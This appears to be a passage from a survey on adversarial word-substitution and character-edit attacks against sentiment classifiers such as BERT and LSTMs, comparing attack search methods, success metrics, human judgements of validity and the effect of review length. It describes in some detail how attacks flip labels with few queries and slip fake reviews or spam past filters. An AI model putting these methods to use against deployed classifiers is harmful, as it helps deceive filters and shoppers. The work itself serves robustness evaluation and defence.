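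SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries each one in every position. For the battery review, that gives 6 × 50 = 300 versions. It tests these in random order until it has found 50 that change the label or has run out. Of those that change the label, it picks the one with the best balance of similarity and fluency. The replacement need not be a synonym, so only this final choice and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8 help preserve the meaning.

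SP-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of the film snippets that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 72.4% for TextFooler under the same minimum similarity. After SP-Attack, BERT classified only 6% of all the snippets correctly. However, calculating κ requires the classifier's gradients. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues suggest that an insider could leak the list of powerful words to people without access to the gradients.

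Single-word attacks matter for very short reviews because an attacker may be able to replace only one word. Alzantot and colleagues' 20% limit, for example, would allow just one replacement in the battery review. But that word is likely to carry much of the opinion. A 32-word film snippet can lose an adjective and still be clearly positive, while "Terrible battery" without its adjective no longer expresses an opinion. The reviews in Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues' datasets averaged 20 and 32 words, so the reported success rates may not hold for six-word reviews.

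### Nouns, verbs and adjectives

Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, studied which parts of speech a convolutional network depends on. They replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with a meaningless placeholder, so their results apply to missing words rather than synonyms.

| Words removed | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
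| None | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| 1% | 85% | 81% | 54% |
| 5% | 70% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 58% | 18% | 62% |
| 15% | 43% | 15% | 61% |

These accuracies do not describe typical reviews. Samadi and Sullivan made 100 altered versions of each of 100 reviews, trained a second network to predict which versions would fool the classifier, and tested only the 100 it rated most likely to. Many of those could be versions of the same few reviews. This may explain why removing 1% of the words lowered accuracy more on IMDB than removing 15%.

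They chose these parts of speech after deleting ten random words at a time from IMDB reviews. Of the deletions that changed the label, 82% included at least one noun. This is weak evidence that nouns matter more than other words, because ten randomly chosen words would include a noun 82% of the time even if only 16% of all words were nouns. The percentages in the table make no difference for a review as short as the battery review, because the program rounds up and removes one word at every setting.

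### When the classifier returns only a label

TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the genetic attacks all need a confidence score, so they don't work on a classifier that returns only a label.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a program that picks 30% of the words in a text at random and replaces them one by one with random synonyms until the classifier's label changes. The result is usually not very similar to the original, so the program restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the label wrong. A genetic search then improves the result.

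Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, start in a similar way but try to use fewer queries. Their program keeps returning to the positions it has already changed and proposes another random synonym for one of them. Before spending a query, it calculates

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)]),

where x is the current version and x′ is the proposed one. The value π is high if the version is fluent and close to the original, and if changes in that position have often produced the wrong label before. The g terms adjust for the change in similarity to the original review. The program compares α with a random number and queries the classifier only if α is larger. If the g terms cancel out, π falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the random number lies between 0 and 1, the program accepts the proposal 75% of the time. Accepting some worse versions lets it escape from dead ends that would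 trap a greedy search.

The next table compares LBA with TextFooler on a BERT classifier of Rotten Tomatoes snippets. Only TextFooler could see the confidence scores.

| Queries allowed | Success of TextFooler | Success of LBA | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 11.4% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 51.9% | 93.6% | 13.9% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 12.1% |

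TextFooler spends about 20 queries ranking the words of an average snippet before replacing any, which leaves few for testing replacements. LBA finds a wrong label quickly and uses the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. But it requires no minimum similarity, so it can count almost any change of label as a success. The other label-only attacks in the test share its random start and had the same success rates, though LBA changes fewer words. On Yelp reviews with 200 queries, it succeeded 97% of the time and changed 8% of the words, while the others changed 17% to 34%.

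The altered texts are not always convincing. In a restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks". Volunteers gave the original label to only 70% of the snippets about films that LBA altered.

Other recent work changes the search. *PivotAttack* (2026) first looks for words that, if left unchanged, keep the label the same whatever happens to the rest of the text. It then replaces those words with synonyms. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) combines existing label-only attacks, because different attacks succeed on different texts. It chooses three out of seven and runs them in a fixed order. If one fails, the next starts again from the original review. There are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible sequences, and *OASIS* searches for a good one on 100 film snippets before using it on other data.

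Most word substitutions prepared on one classifier fail on another, as most character edits do. When Jin and colleagues tested IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one classifier, a second classifier still labelled 75% to 90% of them correctly. *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses several stand-in classifiers to produce multiple altered versions of each text, and counts the attack as successful if any version fools the target classifier. If each version had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 80% of the time, although versions of the same review probably tend to fail together.

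## Measuring the damage and checking that the meaning survives

*SEP-Attack* counts an attack as successful if any of several versions of a review fools the classifier. This can produce a higher success rate than counting one version per review, so readers need to know what each measure counts before comparing results from different papers.

### Accuracy and success

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. An attacker alters those 90, and 27 of them change label.

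| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, A | correct before ÷ all reviews | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack, A′ | still correct ÷ all reviews | 63% |
| Absolute drop | A − A′ | 27 points |
| Relative drop | (A − A′) ÷ A | 30% |
| Attack success rate, S | changed labels ÷ correct before | 30% |
| Success among all reviews | changed labels ÷ all reviews | 27% |

The attacker leaves alone the ten reviews that the classifier already had wrong, so the relative drop equals S, and

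A′ = A × (1 − S).

Here, 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Readers can use this formula to compare a paper that gives success rates with one that gives accuracies, if they know which reviews the success rate counts.

The relative drop in accuracy understates the share of correct labels that random noise makes wrong, because noise can also correct mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and typos turn 27 correct labels into wrong ones and 3 wrong labels into correct ones. Accuracy falls to 66%, a relative drop of 27%, but 30% of the correct labels became wrong.

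### The size and cost of a change

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, measure the size of a change in three ways. For word substitutions, they divide the number of changed words by the number of words. For an attacker's character edits, they divide the edit distance by the number of characters. For rewritten sentences, they use 1 − cos(u, v), where u and v are the vectors of the two texts and

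cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The first two measures can disagree about the same review.

| Altered review | Words changed | Edit distance | Share of 37 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terible battery, died after two days | 17% | 1 | 3% |
| Terrible battrey, died after two days | 17% | 2 | 5.4% |
| Awful battery, died after two days | 17% | 7 | 19% |

Percentage limits are coarse for such a short text. A 5% limit on characters allows the missing letter but not the swapped ones, and a 10% limit on words allows no change.

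The query count is the average number of texts that the attacker submits to the classifier per review. A low count can mean that the search was efficient or that the attacker had few acceptable candidates to try.

No single measure is enough to rank attacks. *ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) describes attacks on an LSTM that classifies Yelp reviews, which averaged 139 words. The program it introduces learns by trial and error which edits work across many reviews.

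| Attack | Success | Words changed | Similarity | Misspelled words | Grammar errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 50.4% | 26.7% | 0.67 | 5.2% | 8.2 |
| ReinforceBug | 46.2% | 5.8% | 0.89 | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| TextFooler | 39.3% | 4.0% | 0.81 | 3.2% | 5.3 |

TextBugger succeeded most often, but it changed about 37 words per review. ReinforceBug did nearly as well with eight.

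### Average case and worst case

A tester who makes many altered versions of each review can summarise the results in two ways. The average-case score is the share of versions the classifier gets right, averaged over the reviews. The worst-case score is the share of reviews for which it gets every version right.

Chen and colleagues calculated both for RoBERTa on 1,000 critics' sentences from SST-2. They made at least 100 versions of each sentence at every noise level, without looking at the classifier's output.

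| Characters changed | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 73.5% | 2.1% |

With 5% of characters changed, a typical altered sentence is nearly as likely to be labeled correctly as a clean one, but someone who can try 100 versions will usually find one that gets the wrong label. The errors must also be concentrated in certain sentences, because more than a third of sentences were labeled correctly in all 100 versions. If every version had the same independent 9.9% chance of a wrong label, almost no sentence would have been, since 0.901¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003.

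A worst-case score covers only the versions the tester tried. When Chen and colleagues used confidence scores to choose which words to edit, the worst-case score at 5% was 66.3%, and this targeted search did less damage than repeated blind edits. They suggest the search was too narrow because it edited only the important words.

Word substitutions show a similar contrast between worst-case and random changes. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) tested BERT on IMDB film reviews. For 89.9% of the reviews, some combination of substitutions changed the label. But when the substitutions were random, about 91% of the reviews kept their label more than 90% of the time.

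Small samples can make either score misleading. The margin of error for a success rate S among n attacked reviews is roughly

±1.96 × √(S(1 − S) ÷ n).

If an attack succeeds on 27 of 90 reviews, the 95% margin of error is 9.5 points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 40%. With 1,000 attacked reviews and the same success rate, the margin falls to under 3 points. Making 100 versions of each review doesn't increase the sample size, because versions of the same review tend to succeed or fail together.

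### Four constraints on a valid change

All these measures assume that the original label is still correct. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, warned that attacks on sentiment analysis must not change the correct label, and found that few researchers had considered this.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, grouped the requirements for altered text into four constraints. The examples here are invented.

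| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | Formidable battery, died after two days |
| Grammar | The change adds no errors | Terrible battery, die after two days |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | T3rr1bl3 b@tt3ry, d1ed aft3r tw0 d@ys |
| Absence of suspicion | Readers don't suspect an alteration | Terrible accumulator, perished after two days |

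Which constraints matter depends on the attack. For example, Morris and colleagues don't expect character edits to satisfy the grammar constraint, because readers can usually work out the intended word.

TextFooler is supposed to meet all four criteria, but it often fails on short film reviews. It changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which sounds unnatural in a review, and "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical.

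In another case, TextFooler reversed the opinion by changing one word. A critic had called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just". BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive, with 99.8% confidence. The attack counts as a success, although "positive" is a reasonable label for the new text.

### Asking people whether the meaning survived

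Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. For each combination of attack and dataset, they randomly picked 100 successful alterations and showed each one, next to its original, to ten crowd workers. The workers rated how much they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

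Morris and colleagues required an average score of 4, which means "agree". TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4. The scores don't reliably show which attack is better, because TextFooler was attacking BERT and the genetic attack was attacking an LSTM.

Morris and colleagues noticed that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. Earlier studies that asked people about similarity may therefore have overestimated how well the attacks preserved meaning.

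Half of TextFooler's alterations and 32% of the genetic attack's increased the number of errors that a grammar checker found in the text. In a separate test, people saw a mix of original film-review snippets and snippets altered by TextFooler. They correctly identified 57% of the altered snippets and mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

### What stricter limits leave

Morris and colleagues then asked people to rate pairs of words and pairs of texts, to find out how high the similarity scores had to be before people agreed that the meaning was the same. The minimum scores were 0.9 for words and 0.98 for texts. They report that TextFooler's minimum for words had been 0.5, although Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. Morris and colleagues added their new minimums and a grammar checker to TextFooler and attacked BERT again.

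| | Film snippets | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning score, original limits | 3.37 | 3.05 | 3.41 |
| Meaning score, stricter limits | 4.18 | 3.94 | 4.06 |
| Success, original limits | 86.6% | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| Success, stricter limits | 10.6% | 5.3% | 13.9% |

The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all three datasets. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it raised success on film snippets from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the limit on text similarity raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

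The same experiment shows that TextFooler had seemed stronger than the genetic attack in earlier results because TextFooler had looser limits. When both searches ran under the same limits on film snippets, the genetic one succeeded slightly more often, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under the original limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones. TextFooler needed far fewer queries, though, at 27 per snippet under the stricter limits against 4,432 for the genetic search.

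Some valid attacks remained. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but positive when "film" became "films". Both versions advise against watching, and a customer could easily write either, so the error is clearly the classifier's.

The 10.6% figure shows that most of TextFooler's original success depended on changes that fail a test based on human judgement. Valid attacks could succeed more than 10.6% of the time, because strict limits also reject some acceptable changes.

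### Why similarity scores miss a reversed opinion

Researchers rely on similarity scores because checking every altered text by hand is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes. But the models that produce these scores can also be fooled. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks them by looking for changes that reverse a text's meaning but still get a high similarity score.

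Words with opposite meanings are a particular problem for sentiment analysis because they occur in similar contexts and so often get similar word vectors. Models that compare whole sentences can also fail to detect a change in meaning, because they usually give similar vectors to sentences that share most of their words.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took news texts and replaced the words that TextFooler had changed with synonyms, opposites or random words. The similarity scores were about as high for opposites as for synonyms. Even with random common words, the scores mostly stayed above about 0.8, while many attacks set their minimum score at 0.85 or lower.

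A simplified calculation shows how this depends on length. Suppose a text's vector is the sum of its word vectors, each of length 1, and that the vectors of different words in the text are at right angles. If an attacker replaces one of n words with a new word whose similarity to the old one is c, and the new word is unrelated to the rest, the similarity of the two texts is

(n − 1 + c) ÷ n.

In the battery review (n = 6), substituting a completely unrelated word (c = 0) gives a similarity of 5/6 = 0.83, which passes BAE's minimum of 0.8. "Wonderful battery, died after two days" would also pass. Under the stricter minimum of 0.98, the new word in a six-word review needs a similarity of at least 0.88 to the word it replaces, but in a 50-word review even an unrelated word would pass. Real models are more complicated, but a minimum that suits long reviews may still be wrong for short ones. If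 "wonderful" is as close to "terrible" as "awful" is, no minimum can reject "wonderful" and still accept "awful".

The specially tuned word vectors that TextFooler uses are better at distinguishing synonyms from opposites. Chiang and Lee found that they did so with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the score was only 0.63 for distinguishing true synonyms from synonyms of another sense of the word, so the vectors might not stop an attacker from replacing "terrible" with "formidable". Chiang and Lee also checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts, and found that 75% of the replacements fitted a different sense of the original word and only 20% fitted the right one.

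The tuned vectors also put other forms of a word, such as "films" for "film", closer to it than true synonyms, which helps explain why these substitutions pass strict limits. Many of them are ungrammatical, but grammar checkers often miss the errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker that Morris and colleagues used reported only 0.97 errors per text.

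### Later studies of readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 adults reviews of at most 50 words from Rotten Tomatoes, IMDB and Yelp. Nine word-substitution attacks had altered the reviews to fool DistilBERT. Participants labelled each review positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table shows five of the attacks.

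| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Average of all nine | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Readers of reviews altered by BAE agreed with the original label only slightly more often than they would by guessing. BAE's filters evidently let through many words that reverse the opinion.

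Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

They also report that grammar errors did not make readers more suspicious, which they found surprising. They may have reversed the answers in their analysis. The questionnaire asked whether the text "respects" the rules of grammar, so "no" meant that it had errors. Readers who answered "no" suspected an alteration 73% of the time, compared with 45% for those who answered "yes".

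TextFooler's result looks much better here than in Morris and colleagues' study because the question was different. A substitution can change what a review means without changing whether it is positive or negative. If it turns a complaint about another product into "Terrible charger, died after two days", the review is still a complaint. Preserving the label is enough for a shop that only counts positive and negative reviews, but a company that wants to know which part failed also needs the meaning to survive.

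By the stricter standard, hardly any attacks are valid. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimates from people's judgments of individual substitutions that 96% to 99% of complete attacks do not preserve the meaning. A text with several substitutions can easily fail such a test because every substitution must be acceptable. If each had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, all three in a text would be acceptable less than 3% of the time.

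Character edits generally preserve meaning better than word substitutions. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 study, three annotators judged 50 successful attacks of each kind at each perturbation rate. An attack was valid if the original label still applied and the part of the text that determined the label kept its meaning.

| Kind of change | Valid at 5% | Valid at 10% | Valid at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
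| Typos | 96% | 94% | 26% |
| Lookalike characters | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Different form of the same word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Words suggested by a language model | 46% | 44% | 32% |

The percentages at the top refer to characters in the first two rows and to words in the others. In a 20-word sentence, 5% is a single word, so one synonym was often enough to spoil the text. With only 50 texts per cell, differences of ten points mean little, but the gap between typos and synonyms at low rates is too large to be chance.

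The annotators' judgements also matched the perturbation rate better than they matched similarity scores, grammar error counts or a language model's fluency estimates. Chen and colleagues therefore give more weight to results at low perturbation rates when they combine results into one score.

### Who needs convincing prose

Some attackers don't need to fool a human reader. Chen, Gao and colleagues argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022) that security research should start from what real attackers want. A spammer may accept clumsy text if it gets past the filter and the reader still understands the offer. A seller who wants only to shift an automatic rating summary may not care how the reviews read.

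Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, note that appearance does matter when a fake review has to get past a filter and then persuade shoppers, who will dismiss it if it looks computer-generated. The researchers asked crowd workers to rate snippets of film reviews from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

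| Text | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Typos | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

All the averages fall on the human side of the scale, even for a typo program that could alter up to half of the words. Readers may have taken the typos for the writer's own. Tonni and colleagues give the example of "gaced" for "graced", which looks like an ordinary typing mistake.

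If any score above 1 counts as suspicion, Tonni and colleagues' readers suspected 71% of the altered texts and 61% of the originals, compared with 60% and 21% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' earlier study. Tonni and colleagues consider the results for altered texts close, but the agreement is superficial because their readers also suspected far more of the originals. If only scores of 4 and 5 count, their readers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals.

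Individual judgements varied widely. Of the 315 snippets rated by three people, only 43 received the same score from all three. People were also more suspicious when Tonni and colleagues told them that most of the texts had been altered. A shopper who expects fake reviews may therefore be harder to fool than these averages suggest.

Researchers still measure text quality mainly with automatic scores. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which attacks detectors of spam and other harmful content, reports similarity, fluency and added grammar errors. It averages these scores over successful attacks only, so a method that succeeds on just a few easy texts could look better than one that also succeeds on difficult texts.

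For a tester, the main question is whether the original label is still correct, even if the text looks odd.

### What to report for short reviews

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 product reviews correctly. A tester attacks those 900, and the classifier changes its label on 270 of them, a success rate of 30%. Three people then label a random 100 of the 270 altered reviews without seeing the originals, and a majority gives the original label to 80. At that rate, about 216 of the 270 changes are valid, which lowers the success rate to about 216/900 = 24%.

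This estimate is cautious because most programs stop at the first edit that changes the label, so they may have missed a valid edit in some of the other 54 reviews. The same people should also label some unaltered reviews, because they will disagree with some of the existing labels there too.

A sound test on short reviews reports:

- the kind of text, the share of positive reviews, and the range of lengths as well as the average
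- clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and the number of reviews behind each success rate, with a margin of error
- average-case results for random noise and worst-case results for a search, with the number of versions or queries allowed per review
- the number of words and characters changed, as well as the percentages
- the share of altered reviews that people give the original label, and, if the attacker needs to convince shoppers, the share that people find suspicious
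- the four parts into which *TextAttack* (2020) divides an attack: its goal, the changes it can make, the constraints on them and the search method.

Results should also be reported separately for each length group. An average over reviews of 5 to 50 words could hide the fact that a classifier performs well on long reviews but fails on short ones. A single substitution is also most likely to change the correct label in a short review.

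## Whether short reviews are easier to disturb

Each word is a larger share of a short review than of a long one, so changing one word seems likely to affect the classification of a short review more. Whether short reviews are easier to disturb depends largely on whether the attacker may change a fixed number of words or a fixed share of them.

### A toy classifier

Suppose a classifier adds up a value for each word and labels a review "positive" only if the total is above zero. A two-word review with values of −3 and +1 totals −2, so its label is "negative". If an attacker hides the first word, the total becomes +1 and the label changes to "positive".

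A longer review has four words of each kind, for a total of −8. Hiding one of the −3 words raises the total to −5, hiding two raises it to −2, and hiding three raises it to +1.

| Review | Words | Total | Words to hide | Share of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One −3, one +1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 50% |
| Four −3, four +1 | 8 | −8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| One −3, one +1, six worth 0 | 8 | −2 | 1 | 12.5% |

In general, a review with n positive and n negative words has a total score of −2n, and hiding k of the negative words raises it to 3k − 2n. The label flips when k is greater than 2n/3. As the review gets longer, the attacker has to hide more words, but the hidden share of the review falls from a half towards a third.

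An attacker who may hide one word can therefore flip the label of the first review but not the second. If the limit is instead 40% of the words, the attacker can hide three words in the second review and none in the first, and so can flip only the second.

The third review is as long as the second, but its label is as easy to flip as the first's because the extra words don't affect the classifier's prediction. The second review's label is harder to flip because several of its words express the same opinion.

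Repetition should help even more against random damage. If a program hides half of the words at random, the first review's label flips half the time. The second review's label flips only if the program hides all four negative words, which has a probability of 1 in 70.

### How many words TextFooler changed

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT with no limit on how many words it could replace. Multiplying the average share of words changed by the average text length gives a rough count of the words changed per text.

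| Dataset | Average words | Share changed | Words changed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film snippets | 20 | 16.7% | about 3 | 11.5% |
| Yelp | 152 | 13.9% | about 21 | 6.6% |
| IMDB | 215 | 6.1% | about 13 | 13.6% |

As in the toy model, the short texts needed fewer changed words, but those words made up a larger share of the text. However, TextFooler changed more words in Yelp reviews than in the longer IMDB reviews. This also held for the LSTM and Kim's network, so length is not the only factor.

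The share also fell more steeply than in a review made entirely of opinion words. Long reviews probably contain more words like those in the third row of the toy table. Li and colleagues, who built TextBugger, note that most sentences in an opinionated text describe facts and only a few express the main opinion.

### One changed word in three datasets

Xu and colleagues compared film snippets with two sets of Yelp reviews, one limited to 50 tokens per review and the other to 200. They trained an LSTM on each dataset and measured its accuracy after an attack replaced one word per review. One attack was TextFooler, and the other was HotFlip, applied to whole words instead of characters.

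| | Film snippets | Yelp, at most 50 tokens | Yelp, at most 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 22 | 34 | 82 |
| Training examples | 8,000 | 407,000 | 2 million |
| Clean accuracy | 78.8% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| After TextFooler | 49.9% | 86.5% | 93.8% |
| After HotFlip | 30.1% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

Changing one word lowered classifier scores by 29 or 49 points on the film snippets, compared with 10 or 4 on the shorter Yelp reviews and 4 or 7 on the longer ones. The drops were clearly largest on the film snippets, which were the shortest texts, but the snippets also differed from the Yelp reviews in at least two ways besides length.

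The classifier for film snippets had about one fiftieth as many training examples as the classifier for the shorter Yelp reviews. Xu and colleagues think more training data may make a classifier harder to attack. They also cite vocabulary, since plain words such as "awful" make restaurant reviews easier to classify than film criticism. The film classifier's accuracy of 78.8% on unaltered text suggests that many snippets were already close to the decision threshold.

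The two Yelp sets are a fairer comparison because they contain the same kind of text, but the results are mixed. TextFooler did more damage to the shorter reviews and HotFlip to the longer ones. One training set was also five times as large as the other.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives an attack more chances to find a weak spot. They base this partly on the finding that altered reviews in the longer set shared more words with their originals and had more similar vectors. But replacing one word leaves a larger share of a long review intact, so these scores tend to rise with length even if the attack is no better.

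The design of the classifier mattered too. On the shorter Yelp reviews, a single HotFlip replacement lowered the LSTM's score by about 4 points and a convolutional network's by about 13. Both networks had the same training data, so neither length nor vocabulary can explain that difference.

### What readers made of the altered reviews

Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge reviews altered by TextFooler, HotFlip and a third attack, TYC, which uses gradients to choose replacement words. Each attack had a mild version, which lowered accuracy on Yelp to about 90%, and a strong version, which lowered it to about 70%. For each version they sampled 50 altered reviews. The classifier had switched half of these from positive to negative and half from negative to positive.

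The workers judged whether the altered review was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it sounded, and whether it was positive or negative. They saw the original only when judging the paraphrase. As a baseline, they also judged the naturalness and sentiment of another 50 reviews that had not been altered. They found most of these fluent and agreed with their labels.

On the shorter Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced reasonable paraphrases. Stronger attacks generally made the text less readable, but workers rated the strong TextFooler attack's output as slightly more fluent than the original reviews.

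All three attacks changed the sentiment of some reviews for human readers too. Xu and colleagues call this a way of cheating, and found it especially evident in the shorter Yelp set. These tests therefore make classifiers look somewhat weaker on short reviews than they are.

For TextFooler and HotFlip, however, workers agreed with the original sentiment more often after the strong attack than after the mild one. With only 50 reviews per version, this difference may be due to chance.

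### Fixed limits and percentage limits

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* comes closer to a fair comparison because it tests film snippets and IMDB reviews with the same types of classifier and the same rule for choosing synonyms, which allows at most five per word. When the limit was one, two or three replaced words, a program tried every permitted combination, so a poor search could not affect the result. When the limit was 25% of the words, the program used a search that did not try every combination. The table shows how often the label changed.

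| Words that may change | BERT, snippets | BERT, IMDB | LSTM, snippets | LSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| Up to 2 | 40.0% | 25.9% | 58.0% | 32.0% |
| Up to 3 | 56.5% | 38.5% | 72.0% | 45.5% |
| Up to 25% of the review | 65.0% | 89.9% | 74.4% | 98.9% |

The snippets were easier to flip when the limit was a fixed number of words, but the IMDB reviews were easier when it was a percentage, as the toy model predicts. A 25% limit allows five changes in an average snippet and 53 in an average IMDB review. Successful attacks on BERT needed an average of only 4.5 changed words per IMDB review and about 2.4 per snippet.

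The tests with fixed limits used samples of about 200 texts, so BERT's gap at one word could be chance, but the gaps at two and three words are too large for that. Besides length, the datasets differ in two ways that could contribute to the gaps. The training data was 9,000 snippets for one and 25,000 reviews for IMDB, and the snippets are sentences by critics, while the IMDB texts are full reviews by viewers.

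Comparing texts within one dataset removes most of these differences. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tested a small character-level convolutional network on every possible one-character edit of critics' sentences from SST-2. Sentences that the network classified correctly after every edit averaged 110 characters, and the rest averaged 93. Longer sentences were harder to disturb, even though they offered more places to make an edit.

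This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "the rest" probably includes sentences that the network had misclassified before any edit. The network classified only 70% of the unedited sentences correctly, and 49% of the sentences were still classified correctly under every edit. More than half of the failures would then have nothing to do with the edits.

A percentage limit on changes gave the opposite result within IMDB. In *DiffuseDef*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) let TextFooler change up to 10% of the tokens in a review and compared several BERT classifiers, most of them with a defence against attacks. All but one resisted a smaller share of attacks as the reviews got longer, and two of the defended classifiers resisted almost none on reviews of more than 300 tokens. At that length TextFooler's limit was 30 or more changed tokens, compared with five in a 50-token review. Its query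 limit also rose with length.

### Why repeated opinions protect a review

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, looked for single words whose replacement changed the label. They trained networks on IMDB reviews cut to 100 words and on critics' sentences from SST cut to 25 words. With one common set of word vectors, they found a replacement that changed the label for about 40% of the words tested in IMDB reviews and 81% in SST sentences.

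Their explanation matches the toy model. In long reviews the decision depends on many words spread through the text, while in short ones it may depend on very few. For some IMDB reviews and networks, they proved that replacing any single word with another, however absurd, would not change the label.

The percentages overstate how vulnerable a good classifier is, because the search required replacement words to be a suitable part of speech but not to have the same meaning. In one example, it replaced "horrible" with "gratifying". The comparison still shows how much a classifier's decision can depend on one word.

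Programs that try to detect attacks are also easier to fool on short texts. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that adds words to a text to set off false alarms. The attack works better on shorter texts, partly because each added word changes them more.

### When the attacker can keep editing

TextBugger can change any number of words as long as the altered text stays similar to the original. Li and colleagues tested it on services from Google, IBM and Microsoft with texts of up to 200 words, and found that length had little effect on the success rate. TextBugger changed more words in longer texts for IBM and Microsoft, but the number hardly varied for Google.

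Length did affect the confidence scores for IBM and Google, which TextBugger changed less on longer texts. This may be because TextBugger stops once the label flips, and a single edit to a long text may move its score only just past the threshold.

Tests of TextBugger on ten outside classifiers also show no consistent effect of length. Its success rate averaged 90% on film snippets and 89% on the longer IMDB reviews. It succeeded more often on the snippets against four of the classifiers and less often against the other six. But many of the rates were close to 100%, which leaves little room for length to make a difference. When rates are that high, the number of edits needed is a better measure.

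Classifiers are not clearly more robust to random changes in long reviews either, although the toy model predicts that they would be. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, BERT withstood random synonym substitutions about equally well on the snippets and on the IMDB reviews. In Kumar and colleagues' test of keyboard typos, BERT's score fell further on IMDB than on critics' sentences. BERT can process at most 512 tokens, and typos split words into more tokens, so the ends of some long reviews may have been cut off.

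### Separating length from everything else

Length probably explains only a small part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, BERT's rate of one-word failures was 20% on the snippets and 13% on film reviews ten times as long, while the LSTM's was 36% and 16%. The shorter Yelp reviews were only about one and a half times as long as Xu and colleagues' film snippets, yet accuracy fell only a third as much with TextFooler and an eleventh as much with HotFlip. Training data, vocabulary and the attacks' loose rules on preserving meaning must account for much of the difference.

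A better test would change the length of a review while keeping its subject and original wording. For the battery review, a tester could write three versions:

- "Terrible battery, died after two days"
- "Terrible battery, died after two days. I ordered it in March for my camera"
- "Terrible battery, died after two days. The replacement was useless and leaked everywhere"

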